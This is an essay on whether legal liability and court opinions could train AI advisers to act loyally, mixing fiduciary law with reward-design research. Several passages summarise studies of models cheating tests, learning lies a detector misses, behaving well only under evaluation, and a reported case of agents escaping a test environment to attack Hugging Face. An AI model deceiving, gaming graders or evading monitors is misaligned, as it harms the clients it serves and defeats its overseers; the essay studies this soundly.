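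A court may also order a loyal fiduciary to pay. Let f be the chance that the grader penalises a loyal answer. If S is the total sanction and loyalty otherwise scores 0, a loyal answer averages −fS and a disloyal one g − pS, so loyalty is better only if

(p − f)S > g.

With p at 0.1 and f at 0.05, the sanction has to be more than 20 instead of 10. If the grader flags loyal and disloyal answers equally often, no sanction will work.

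Research on training with unreliable graders uses the same difference between the two rates. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) examines when grading errors only slow learning and when they make it collapse. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the results, models learned when the difference was positive, learned nothing when it was zero and collapsed when it was negative. For the same difference, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than rejecting right ones. That is a bad sign for a grader modelled on liability, which would presumably err mostly by letting breaches go unpunished.

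Random mistakes in a reward can do little harm to training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the model Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and sometimes inverted all the test results for a group of answers. With 20 per cent of groups inverted, the model's average score stayed within 1 percentage point of normal training, and with 30 per cent it was about 2 points lower, though the statistical uncertainty allows for larger losses. Performance dropped substantially when 40 per cent of groups were inverted. They explain that an inverted group pushes the model exactly the wrong way, but the correct groups outnumber the inverted ones. With 30 per cent inverted, the average push is still in the right direction, at 40 per cent of its normal strength.

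This is only partly reassuring for fiduciary duties. In that experiment, a wrong answer that the grader misses earns no more than a correct one, so there is in effect nothing to gain from disloyalty. An adviser is tempted to be disloyal because the commission fund pays more. In that case, the grader has to be accurate enough, or the sanction large enough, to outweigh the difference.

Real graders also make mistakes in patterns that a model can learn. Wong and colleagues compared real graders with simulated ones that made random mistakes. The simulated graders, at 70 and 90 per cent accuracy, prevented cheating at least as well as real graders of the same or higher accuracy. Plesner and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they replaced the tests with a small language model that predicted the test results. The best score in training was 0.704, compared with 0.900 for normal training, though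 a larger grader reached 0.871. They ran each of these graders only once.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) ran the experiment closest to the adviser's case. They created about 65,000 dialogues, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer, and simulated a cheap reviewer who prefers the deceptive answer unless a lie detector flags it. An expensive reviewer checks the flagged answers. The cheap reviewer is a little like a client who is happy with the advice until something prompts a lawsuit. An undetected lie scored 2, a truthful answer 1 and a caught lie −1.

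Models trained with GRPO mostly lied unless the detector caught at least 70 to 75 per cent of lies. Lying should have become less rewarding than honesty at a much lower detection rate, p, of one third, above which the expected reward for lying, 2(1 − p) − p, is less than 1. With a detector that caught 57 per cent of lies, 93 per cent of the trained model's answers were lies, and with one that caught 95 per cent, 8 per cent were. These detection rates applied to the lies in the original dialogues, and some models learned to tell lies that the detector was more likely to miss.

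Cundy and Gleave also found ways to keep models honest with a weaker detector. One was to train on the fixed pairs of answers instead of the model's own attempts, which gives the model less opportunity to learn which lies the detector misses. With this method, fewer than 25 per cent of answers were deceptive at realistic detection rates. Another was to penalise the model for moving too far from an honest starting point. With a detector that caught about 70 per cent of lies, a strong enough penalty brought lying close to zero.

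The probability of detection, p, depends on the model being graded as well as on the grader. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), the same monitor caught 86 per cent of one model's cheating on a set of programming tasks and 61 per cent of the cheating by a group of other models, mainly because the models cheated on different tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent from a stronger one. A sanction of 2 would outweigh a gain of 1 at a detection rate of 68 per cent, but at 17 per cent the sanction would have to be almost 6. A sanction set at the start of training may therefore be too small by the end.

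A well-designed penalty can still prevent cheating. In *hacktrace* (2026), researchers trained another programming model, Qwen3-8B, and subtracted a monitor's score from its reward. After extended training, the model cheated in 0.0 per cent of attempts and solved the problem honestly in 21.3 per cent. With another monitor fitted to the same labels, it cheated in 50.9 per cent and solved the problem honestly in 12.5 per cent. But the better monitor lost its advantage when the researchers halved the weight of the penalty. Wong and colleagues also found that light penalties failed. Heavier penalties prevented more cheating, but in one setting where the penalty was twice the reward for a correct solution, 40 per cent of runs deteriorated until the model gave only incorrect answers.

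### Planted conflicts and unlimited penalties

Supporters of training can reasonably reply to much of this that a developer need not accept the legal system's p. A client has to notice the commission before anyone can sue, but a developer can inspect every simulated conversation. The developer can also write the conflict of interest into the simulation. If the developer states in the instructions that one fund pays a $5,000 commission and a similar fund pays none, the grader already has the material facts. It only has to check what the model recommended and disclosed, so p can be close to 1 and false alarms rare. A net penalty of 1 would then be more than enough.

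Cundy and Gleave's dialogues show how to plant facts on a large scale. In one, the model plays an app that recommends entertainment. Its instructions include an internal record that a fault caused it to recommend unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. Because the record is in the instructions, anyone can tell which answer is a lie. Similar dialogues about commissions, referral fees or a company's own products could give an adviser model more practice with conflicts of interest than any human adviser gets in a career.

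The reply is strongest for conflicts that the developer has thought of. Wong and colleagues trained a detector on answers from earlier runs in which models had used the programming loophole, and it prevented cheating from taking over both in repeats of those runs and in new ones. A detector for fabrications in biographies did much worse, catching 68 per cent of those in its training data but only about 30 per cent of those that appeared while the model was learning. In real use, an adviser model may likewise meet conflicts that nobody planted, such as a benefit to its developer that does not look like a commission. Developers can test for this by leaving some kinds of conflict out of training and checking whether the model still discloses them.

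Simulated penalties also stop affecting the model once training ends, so the developer has to hope that it learned to be loyal outside simulations too. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, a critique of a proposal to build AI agents that obey the law, warns of "performative compliance", in which a model behaves lawfully under evaluation but not when oversight weakens. She recommends tests designed to reveal such differences, along with monitoring after release.

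Monitoring can bring some of the advantages of simulation into real use. If reviewers check a random 2 per cent of conversations, p no longer depends on whether clients notice a breach. But without other checks p cannot exceed 0.02, so a developer who feeds the results back into training would need a sanction of more than 50 for a gain of 1. The reviewers also lack the planted facts, so they may have to find out what the company earned from each fund and what the client needed, and some breaches will look like ordinary advice.

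A court can order a trustee to pay 50 times his profit, but if he goes bankrupt he will pay only what he has, so the prospect of a larger award does not deter him further. A model's score has no such floor, so a developer can impose the full penalty in training, even one that no defendant could pay. In simulation, where the probability of detection (p) is close to 1, there is little need for penalties this large.

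Large sanctions might be useful in simulation, but elsewhere false alarms make them risky. Suppose loyal advice has a reward of 0.5, the sanction is 100 and reviewers wrongly penalise 1 per cent of loyal answers. Loyal advice then averages 0.5 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.5. A model that can decline to advise, for a score of 0, will learn to turn clients away.

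## Whether liability imposed on a company reaches its AI model

If no developer writes the legal sanction into a reward function, the sanction can affect a model only through the people who pay it. Suppose a brokerage rents the adviser model from a developer and offers it to clients. The model recommends the commission fund to the retired client without mentioning the $5,000, and the client sues and wins. Whether the model changes depends on what the brokerage and the developer do about the judgment.

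### Who answers for the model

The client cannot sue the model. Blycha and colleagues discuss *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which the airline argued that its chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own statements. The tribunal called this "remarkable" and held the airline responsible.

Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, leads to a similar result. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the standard American definition of agency as a fiduciary relationship between two persons who both agree to it. A language model is not a legal person, so under this definition it cannot owe the client any duty, although the brokerage can if it has taken on a fiduciary role.

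The developer is further from the client. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a US federal court declined to dismiss a claim that a company supplying AI software to screen job applicants had acted as the employer's agent. By analogy, the developer might be the brokerage's agent, but it would then owe its loyalty to the brokerage, which may be happy with the commissions.

Kolt uses agency law mainly to identify what can go wrong with AI agents. He imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which methods the agent may use, when it should ask for consent or whether it may delegate. Kolt thinks agency law can help here, but he doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work as well on AI agents as they do on people, because AI agents act so fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.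 He argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to support liability.

Some legal rules also depend on what a defendant intended, and a model may not intend anything. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Kolt cites, propose in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024) that the law use objective standards instead, such as what a reasonable person would have done. Responsibility would fall on the people and companies that make and use the AI.

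Fiduciary law needs less adjustment than most areas of law, since the fiduciaries in *Boardman* had to give up their profits even though they had acted honestly. Intention matters more when a court considers punitive damages or an allowance for the fiduciary's work, and the court could then ask what people at the company knew. If engineers noticed that the model favoured the commission fund and released the model anyway, their knowledge would count against the company.

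### The legal feedback loop

Blycha and colleagues argue that the feedback loop through which an adult learns from legal consequences also works for children and corporations. For a child, the law divides the loop between child and parent, but the parent can supervise the child and correct what goes wrong. A corporation has no feelings, but it acts through people who can lose their jobs or become personally liable.

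With an AI agent, the law again splits the feedback loop between two parties, since the agent acts but whoever is responsible for it is sanctioned. Blycha and colleagues argue that the responsible person cannot supervise thousands of conversations as they happen, and that nothing carries the sanction back to the agent to influence its next act. The problem grows if an agent creates further agents that the responsible person does not know about.

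As a remedy, they propose their own system, which would register every AI agent to a legal person and attach machine-readable contracts to it. Before each act, software would check the contracts and allow the act, refuse it or refer it elsewhere. The responsible person could then amend the contracts based on the record.

Such a check could block any sale where the client had not received a statement of the commission. Less obvious disloyalty would be much harder to block, although Blycha and colleagues include fiduciary duty among the concepts they want to turn into automatic procedures.

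This system does not require the agent to learn. Blycha and colleagues say it would close the loop whether or not the agent later behaved differently, which they call an "open empirical question". They are running simulations to compare their system with existing controls and plan to publish the results separately.

Their comparison with corporations also suggests a simpler way for liability to change the model, through the developer's employees. Blycha and colleagues would object that a human carries out each act of an ordinary corporation, while nobody at the brokerage takes part in the model's conversations. That makes it harder to stop a breach as it happens, but not necessarily to prevent the next one. The developer's employees can change the model after a breach, much as a carmaker can redesign its brakes after a crash without having supervised the driver.

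Retraining can spread a lesson better than a judgment against a human adviser. Other advisers learn from the judgment only if they hear about it and take it seriously. If a developer successfully retrains an adviser model, everyone who uses the new version benefits.

### What the company does with a judgment

The brokerage now owes the client $5,000. It also has the court's account of one conversation, but can't tell from that whether the model hides commissions from most clients or from one in ten thousand.

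The developer can test whether retraining worked by putting the client's questions to the model 1,000 times before retraining and 1,000 times afterwards. If the model recommends the commission fund without disclosing the commission 600 times before and 5 times after, the retraining has worked, at least for those questions. Nobody can run this test on a human adviser. But it requires the old model and a record of the conversation, and the developer would also have to test other conflicts of interest.

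The brokerage may have cheaper options than retraining, which it can't do if only the developer has access to the weights. It could change the model's instructions, print a notice beneath every recommendation or stop selling the fund. Dropping the fund would protect its clients from that conflict more reliably than retraining would. But the developer's model would be unchanged, and might give the same bad advice at another brokerage that still sold the fund.

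Liability imposed on a company can also fail to influence the people who build its model. If the legal department pays the judgment while the engineers earn bonuses for sales, the engineers have little reason to change the model. Suing individuals might help. Florida sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*.

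Sometimes a company changes its model before anyone sues. Sen's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* describes a suit that Bowen Wan's parents filed against OpenAI on 27 October 2026, eight months after her death. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to reduce her epilepsy medication and hide this from her doctors. OpenAI responded that the case involved an older version, and that newer models are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention. If so, this suit did not cause the improvement, but fear of such suits may have contributed, as another family had sued OpenAI in August 2025 over their son's suicide.

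Even a company that wants to learn from a judgment may not know which way to change the model. In March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI over a woman who had settled a disability claim and signed away her right to reopen it. *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (National Law Review, 2026) reports the allegations that she asked ChatGPT whether her lawyer was gaslighting her and that it answered yes. She then tried to reopen the case, and the insurer alleges that ChatGPT helped her with at least 44 court filings.

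If Nippon Life wins its suit against OpenAI, OpenAI might train ChatGPT to take the user's side less often. But a loyal, competent lawyer would have told this user that she had no case, and would still take her side when she had one. The size of the award would not help an engineer decide which of these two behaviors to train.

### How liability can work before release

If the prospect of liability leads companies to build loyal models in the first place, liability need not reach an existing model. Whether companies do this depends on how much prevention costs, how many people use the model and who profits from a breach.

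Suppose the adviser model has 100,000 conversations a year. In a tenth of them, it carelessly recommends a bad fund, which costs the client $2,000 and earns the company nothing. Better testing and training would prevent 9,000 of these 10,000 mistakes and cost $1 million. If clients recover their losses only 1 per cent of the time, the company would save 9,000 × 0.01 × $2,000 = $180,000 in liability, which is less than it would spend. With a million conversations, it would save $1.8 million for the same $1 million.

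A widely used model can therefore be worth improving even when p, the probability of liability, is low, because the developer can spread the cost of one improvement over every conversation. Human advisers each have to learn to be careful separately.

This advantage disappears if the company profits from the bad advice. If it receives a $5,000 commission each time, preventing 9,000 breaches costs it $45 million in lost commissions, plus the $1 million for training. Disgorgement at p = 0.01 would have taken back only $450,000 of those commissions. With more users, the company has even less reason to prevent breaches, because commissions grow faster than expected repayments. Even if every client recovered the commission, disgorgement alone would give the company no reason to pay for the training, and it would be cheaper to stop taking commissions.

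AI developers are already acquiring interests that could conflict with those of their users. PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google* reports that OpenAI launched a self-service advertising system for US businesses on 5 May 2026. OpenAI describes its advertising as contextual, meaning it is based more on the current topic than on the user's past behaviour. Selling advertisements gives OpenAI something to gain if ChatGPT's advice favours advertisers, though it does not mean that it does.

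Disloyalty is easier to profit from when each client loses only a little. If a million clients lose $20 each, they lose $20 million together, but hardly any of them will sue alone. A class action can combine their claims, but someone has to bring it and pursue it to the end. In *Noel v. Perplexity*, the plaintiff accused the AI company Perplexity of disclosing users' conversations to Meta and Google for targeted advertising, then dropped the case (Batt, 2026, *As Companies Monetize AI, Courts Will Weigh In*).

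The company's terms may also prevent clients from suing as a group, or limit what each can recover. If the terms capped each client's recovery at the $240 annual subscription fee, a company that owed a client $5,000 would keep about 95 per cent of it. Courts may refuse to let a fiduciary rely on terms like these. In *McNeil*, the Delaware court reviewed the trustees' decisions even though the trust document did not allow review.

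A contract between the brokerage and the developer can determine which of them pays. If the brokerage has agreed to cover the developer's losses, it pays, but it cannot change the model's weights. It can still demand a better model or switch to another developer, so the developer may face some pressure. Developers also can't be sure that their customers will pay. Blycha and colleagues quote Anthropic's warning to investors that it may face claims even if the customer "configured, deployed, or supervised the agent".

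Insurance can weaken or strengthen a developer's incentive to improve its model. If an insurer charged every company the same premium, a careful developer would save little. If the insurer tested models and charged more for those that hid commissions, developers would have a reason to improve them before any client complained. But insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay, so they have little reason to charge for breaches that nobody will discover. And if insurance covered disgorgement, the company could keep the profit from its disloyalty.

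Insurance may not be available for the worst harms. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organisations suing five AI companies cite a statement by Anthropic that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This matters less for hidden commissions, which cause much smaller losses.

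Uncertainty about liability already affects which agents companies allow. Blycha and colleagues report that banks have begun to block outside AI agents from customers' accounts. A former head of AI at Morgan Stanley explained that there were no agreed standards for verifying an agent or deciding who is liable when it goes wrong. Blocking agents protects customers from disloyal ones but also shuts out loyal ones, so it gives developers little reason to make their agents more loyal.

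### The lawsuits of 2026

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed *People v. OpenAI Foundation* in San Francisco. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models without adequate safeguards despite knowing they were dangerous, and misled the public about safety.

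According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, Bonta brings two claims, for unfair competition and public nuisance. He does not plead breach of fiduciary duty, which isn't surprising, since neither Hugging Face nor the general public had put OpenAI in charge of their affairs. No court has ruled on the claims.

The case still offers some evidence of how a judgment might affect a model. Bonta seeks disgorgement and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000 in penalties, though a different way of counting might produce a much larger sum. Disgorgement could also cost more, but it's hard to tell which of OpenAI's profits came from testing its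 models unsafely.

An order to change how OpenAI works could matter more than an order to pay money. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the suit would force the company to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. These measures would make it harder for a model to escape, but they would not train the model to refrain from trying.

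OpenAI made changes before any judgment. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the company described stronger controls on agents, "more isolated" test environments and faster intervention when models misbehave. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, OpenAI had also created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. The prospect of liability may have encouraged these changes, but OpenAI also had its reputation and its own security to protect.

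Liability can discourage a company from looking for misconduct. Bonta relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including the 80 incidents and a research report on the difficulty of supervising more capable models. He also accuses the company of withholding details from his investigation, but its spokesperson says it will continue to share information. If a brokerage searched its records and found 9,000 hidden commissions, it could use them as examples for retraining, but it would also have created evidence for 9,000 claims. Lower penalties for companies that report their own breaches could reduce this problem.

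Some of the other suits come closer to alleging disloyalty. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits that state attorneys general filed on 14 October. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, but they also raise concerns about agents acting deceptively or maliciously against the user's intentions. Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

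Apparently no 2026 suit claims that an AI agent's disloyalty breached a fiduciary duty to its user, although one could easily have gone unreported. Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of interfering with a contract, abusing legal process and practising law without a licence. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs rely only on unfair competition law.

A lawyer who passed clients' secrets to an advertiser could face a claim for breach of fiduciary duty. Saje Lim, a California resident, makes a similar accusation against OpenAI, alleging that tracking code on the ChatGPT website sent users' queries and identifying information to Meta and Google without consent (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google*, 2026). The suit relies on two privacy statutes and the California Constitution (Top Class Actions, 2026), so Lim may not have to show that OpenAI was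 a fiduciary. If Lim wins, OpenAI could comply by removing the code from its website, without changing the model.

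## Court opinions as labelled examples, and the conduct that never reaches court

A judgment against the brokerage may never change the model that gave the bad advice, but other developers can turn the court's opinion into a training example. Nobody has to threaten a developer or a model for this to work. Human advisers learn from opinions similarly, mostly through textbooks and compliance courses.

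### Law as information

Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, contrasts this use of law with the more familiar one of deterring bad behaviour. He starts from the problem that nobody can list in advance what an AI system should do in every situation. People who write contracts and statutes have the same problem, and often deal with it by using standards, such as the duty of loyalty. Judges have applied that duty to a market lease, a purchase of shares and a contract to recover a dead man's assets. The duty doesn't mention fund commissions, but someone who has read enough of these decisions can make a good guess about how it applies to a new kind of payment. A language model can process more of them than any lawyer could read.

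Nay also thinks law has a better claim to guide AI than surveys or developers' beliefs, because law has democratic backing and courts can settle disputes about what it requires. Where no court has ruled, he would ask legal experts. He accepts that law partly reflects who held power in the past. The democratic argument is weaker for fiduciary law than for statutes because judges developed much of it, although legislatures can change it and sometimes have.

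Nay's other paper on the subject, *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023), illustrates the benefit with an imaginary AI adviser. In the first version, the client tells it to maximise her expected wealth at retirement, and it takes enormous risks. In the second, she tells it to maximise her chance of having at least a comfortable minimum, and it makes her rich in assets she cannot sell without destroying their price. In the third, she adds that it must serve as her fiduciary. If the model has learned what fiduciaries may and may not do, this instruction rules out many mistakes nobody thought to list.

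Opinions also usually contain what the size of an award leaves out, namely which decision was the breach and whether the fiduciary was honest.

### Nay's experiment

The phrase "serve as a fiduciary" only helps if the model understands it, so Nay tested whether language models could predict how courts had assessed fiduciaries' conduct. Fastcase, a legal data company, supplied more than 18,000 opinions from 2018 to 2022 in which US federal district courts and state courts mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty. Nay kept the 1,000 that discussed fiduciary duties most extensively.

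He then used text-davinci-003, at that time OpenAI's latest language model, to turn each opinion into a series of steps in order of time. Each step had three parts:

- the state, meaning the relevant circumstances
- the action that the alleged fiduciary or a related person took
- the legal reward, meaning the court's assessment of that action as positive, negative or unsure.

Nay used the same model to review its output and dropped the opinions where the model was not confident that the steps usefully described real fiduciary conduct. This left just over 500 opinions, with a median of seven steps each.

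Nay's printed example concerns the retirement plan of M&T Bank's employees. In one step, the state is that the plan failed to use its bargaining power to obtain the cheapest class of shares. The bank's action is to leave employees in more expensive funds with identical management, and the legal reward is negative. This is close to the adviser's case, although some of the steps describe only what the employees alleged.

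Nay gave three models the state and the action and asked them for the legal reward. He scored them only on steps with a positive or negative label. The two labels were about equally common, so a model that always gave the same one would have been right about 50 per cent of the time. Curie, a small model from 2020, scored 27 per cent, text-davinci-002 scored 73 per cent and text-davinci-003 scored 78 per cent. The models could also answer "unsure", which was never correct on these steps, and this may be why curie did worse than chance.

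These results are now mainly of historical interest. All three models are long out of date, and Nay called the figures provisional because a team of paralegals had yet to check the labels, after which he planned to release a larger dataset. He proposed using the labels for reinforcement learning but tested only prediction, so the experiment cannot show whether a model that recognises disloyalty would behave more loyally.

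The experiment has other weaknesses. The highest-scoring model, text-davinci-003, also wrote the descriptions and labels, and its own phrasing may have been easier for it to interpret. The models' training data may also have included the outcomes of some cases, because many American court opinions are on the internet, as are news reports about them. Nay argues that the models could not have memorised the answers because his dataset was not online, but that does not rule out training on these other sources.

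### Facts written after the verdict

*The Law and NLP* (2023), a review of research on legal language processing, points out that judges typically shape their account of the facts with an outcome in mind, which makes those accounts a poor basis for predicting that outcome.

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured the effect on 33,158 claims from UK Employment Tribunal decisions. Their models predicted whether each claim succeeded from a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts. The researchers then searched 5,000 three-word phrases and identified 200 that gave away the result, such as "respondents failed to". A simple model given only those 200 phrases still predicted outcomes well, and did better than law PhD students who specialised in employment law and had the full summaries.

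Nay's printed example contains similar phrases. Three of its six steps describe the bank or its plan as having failed to do something, and all three are labelled negative. A classifier that relies on this wording may score well on court opinions but miss the adviser model's breach, because nobody has written in the conversation transcript that the adviser failed to disclose anything.

Developers can reduce the problem by removing such phrases before training. When Watson and colleagues did this, their model's performance hardly fell, so the summaries also contained real information about who would win. Some clues may have survived, though, because it is hard to agree on what counts as one. Two legal reviewers agreed on 73 per cent of a sample of 30 phrases.

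The problem is common in this field. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) cites a review by Medvedeva and McBride of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12 did so, and their accuracy was much lower. Many of the others used the text of the judgment, including the verdict. Nay's method is better because the models did not see the court's assessment, but a fair test would use documents from before the decision. Watson and colleagues describe an earlier study of the European Court of Human Rights in which models performed worse on such documents. They add that the documents may leave out information the court later relied on, which could explain part of the drop.

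### Rewards from legal texts since 2023

Since Nay's experiment, several groups have derived rewards from legal texts. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, built a dataset of 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments. A language model converted each judgment into a tree of legal issues, with the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion on each. Answers were scored out of 10, with 5 points for the correct final order, 2 for mentioning the issues and 3 for reaching the court's conclusions on them.

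Lee and colleagues then trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, with GRPO, using the points as the reward. It became better at predicting the final order and the court's conclusions, but it mentioned fewer issues. They think this is because getting an issue wrong tends to damage the rest of the answer more than leaving it out, so the model learned to avoid doubtful issues. If it is unclear whether a client's consent was informed, an adviser model with the same tendency might not raise the issue.

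Lee and colleagues also tried giving an untrained model relevant statutes and earlier cases along with the question. This raised its total score by about 0.4 points and improved all three parts of the score. With this method, developers can also add a new court decision to the collection and have it influence the model's answers without retraining.

Other work has concentrated on criminal law. *JPO* (2026) rewards a model for each correct link between the facts, the statute, the charge and the sentence. It improved predictions in Chinese criminal cases, but nobody has tested it on civil ones. *LegalEvolver* (2026) compares successful and failed attempts at the same case and rewards search queries that address the unresolved legal issue. Reinforcement learning has not always helped. *ReGal* (2025) trained a model on Indian judgments using feedback from another AI model, and the trained model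 did worse than ordinary supervised models.

Some rewards measure the quality of a legal answer instead of its agreement with a court. *LexReward* (2026) scores style, the treatment of facts and statutes, and the order and completeness of the reasoning, and training improved each of these. The choice of measure matters. When *Better Call Reward* (2026) rewarded a legal model for surface features such as length and the number of citations, the model drifted towards non-committal answers, and the share of answers in the required format fell from 90 to 11 per cent. This is unsurprising, because a bare "Answer: Yes" would have scored about −1.1 under that reward, while the model averaged about 1.0 in the second half of training.

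*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes a stricter reward. A model translates legal text into a computer program, which earns full credit if it passes a set of tests, partial credit if it is well formed but fails them, and otherwise nothing. This approach works better for a tax rule than for the duty of loyalty. Where the reasoning depends on earlier cases, the software can check that a cited case exists, that the quotation is accurate and that the analogy has the right structure, but not whether a court would accept the analogy.

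All of these projects train models to analyse law, not to act loyally towards a client. Apparently nobody has published an attempt to train loyalty with rewards from fiduciary opinions, though such work may exist. Lee and colleagues left out judgments where the judge had discretion over the order, because those have no single correct answer. A fiduciary dataset built the same way would probably lose cases like *Boardman*, where the court had to decide how much to allow the fiduciaries for their work.

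### Which disputes end in an opinion

Even a perfect set of labels would cover only the disputes that courts decide. These differ from the rest of what fiduciaries do, partly because clients discover some breaches more easily than others. A client may notice a commission on a fee statement, but is unlikely to find a payment between two companies they have never heard of.

Cost also keeps disputes out of court. A client who has lost $2,000 would be unwise to spend $20,000 on a lawsuit, even if they could also recover a $5,000 commission. Court opinions therefore presumably overrepresent disputes about large trusts, companies and pension plans. Many consumer contracts also require arbitration, a private procedure that usually produces no public opinion.

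There is already some evidence of this in disputes about AI. *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of US federal opinions on AI, found that the disputes were typically between companies. Courts often dismissed claims without considering the alleged harm, either because of an arbitration clause or because the person suing lacked standing (the right to bring the claim). Several kinds of harm listed in catalogues of AI incidents rarely appeared in the opinions.

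Settlement removes further cases, and the classic account of which ones is by Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*. As Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025), explain, their model places each dispute on a line according to how far the defendant departed from what the law requires. Beyond a certain point, the court will find the defendant liable. Both sides know where that point is, but each can only estimate, with some error, where their own case lies. They go to trial when

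client's estimated chance of winning − adviser's estimate of the same chance > (trial costs − settlement costs) / sum at stake.

Suppose a client claims $100,000, a trial would cost each side $15,000 and settling would cost nothing. The right-hand side is then 0.3. If the client thinks the case lies exactly at the legal boundary, they put their chance of winning at 50 per cent. An adviser whose estimate is one standard deviation (a typical error) more favourable to himself would put it at 16 per cent. The client won't accept less than $35,000 and the adviser won't pay more than $31,000, so they go to trial.

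Suppose the breach is clear, but the two sides still disagree as much about where the case lies on the line. That disagreement now hardly affects their estimates of the client's chance of winning, which might be 99.9 per cent for the client and 97.7 per cent for the adviser. The client would accept as little as $84,900 and the adviser would pay up to $112,700, so they should be able to settle. Weak claims settle for small sums for the same reason. Close cases are therefore the most likely to reach a judge, and opinions should contain many half-disclosed commissions but relatively few plain thefts.

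Priest and Klein also predicted that, if both sides had the same amount at stake, the plaintiff's success rate at trial would approach 50 per cent as their estimates became more accurate. The roughly even split in Nay's labels doesn't support this prediction, because he labelled separate steps, not whole cases. Klerman and Lee report that nearly all studies have found success rates other than 50 per cent. Priest and Klein assumed that about 99 per cent of disputes settled, but a better estimate for the United States is about two-thirds. Judges decide many of the remaining cases without a trial.

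Later theories start from the fact that one side often knows more than the other. An adviser knows whether he took the commission, and if he did, he has good reason to settle. The advisers who go to court would then be innocent more often than those who settle. Klerman and Lee describe a study of medical malpractice claims that found this pattern. Experts judged from the claim files whether there had been a medical error. Of the claims with errors, 10 per cent went to trial, compared with 23 per cent of those without.

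Selection can also work the other way. Klerman studied private criminal prosecutions in thirteenth-century England, where for a time judges unexpectedly took jury verdicts in cases the parties had already settled. Juries found 82 per cent of defendants guilty in unsettled cases and 37 per cent in settled ones. Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018), in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, found very similar distributions of settlements and court awards in New York. They thought selection might be small or absent there, but showed that models with selection could also explain the data.

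To correct for selection in fiduciary cases, a developer would therefore need to know in which direction it skews them. None of these studies is about fiduciaries, although doctors, like fiduciaries, know more than the person suing them.

Selection does less harm if the developer only wants the model to learn where the legal boundary lies. Close cases are the most informative about that boundary, and a language model hardly needs court opinions to learn that stealing from a client is wrong. Klerman and Lee also reject Priest and Klein's claim that we can infer nothing about the legal standard from success rates at trial. But a developer cannot learn from opinions how common breaches are, and opinions contain little of the ordinary loyal conduct that a model should imitate.

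### When silence counts as approval

A developer who wants examples of ordinary conduct could mislabel many breaches by treating a decision as loyal whenever no court has condemned it. Suppose advisers make 100,000 decisions, of which 2,000 are breaches. Clients discover 200 of these, sue over 50 and settle 35, and courts find a breach in the other 15. The developer would then label the remaining 1,985 breaches as loyal.

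| Stage | Breaches | Share of all breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | 2,000 | 100% |
| Discovered | 200 | 10% |
| Sued on | 50 | 2.5% |
| Judged | 15 | 0.75% |

The developer would label 99,985 decisions "no breach", and 1,985 of those labels would be wrong. Although 98 per cent of the dataset's labels would be correct, it would mislabel more than 99 per cent of the breaches. A classifier that always output "no breach" would match almost every label.

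In this example, learning that no court has condemned a decision lowers the chance that it is a breach only from 2 per cent to 1.985 per cent, so the lack of a judgment is very weak evidence of loyalty.

In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, training still worked with far more errors than this, but those errors were random, whereas the errors here all mislabel breaches as loyal conduct.

The developer can correct for this if every breach is equally likely to end in a judgment. A model that learned the labels perfectly would then assign each breach a 0.75 per cent chance of being labelled a breach, and each loyal decision a zero chance. The developer could divide by 0.0075 to recover the true probabilities. But suppose that 1,000 of the breaches are visible on a fee statement, 1,000 are well hidden, and all 15 judgments concern visible ones. The model would assign visible breaches a 1.5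 per cent chance and hidden ones zero, and rescaling would leave the hidden ones at zero.

If the developer used this model as a grader, it would score well-hidden commissions the same as loyal advice. Training could then steer the adviser model towards the kinds of disloyalty that clients don't notice.

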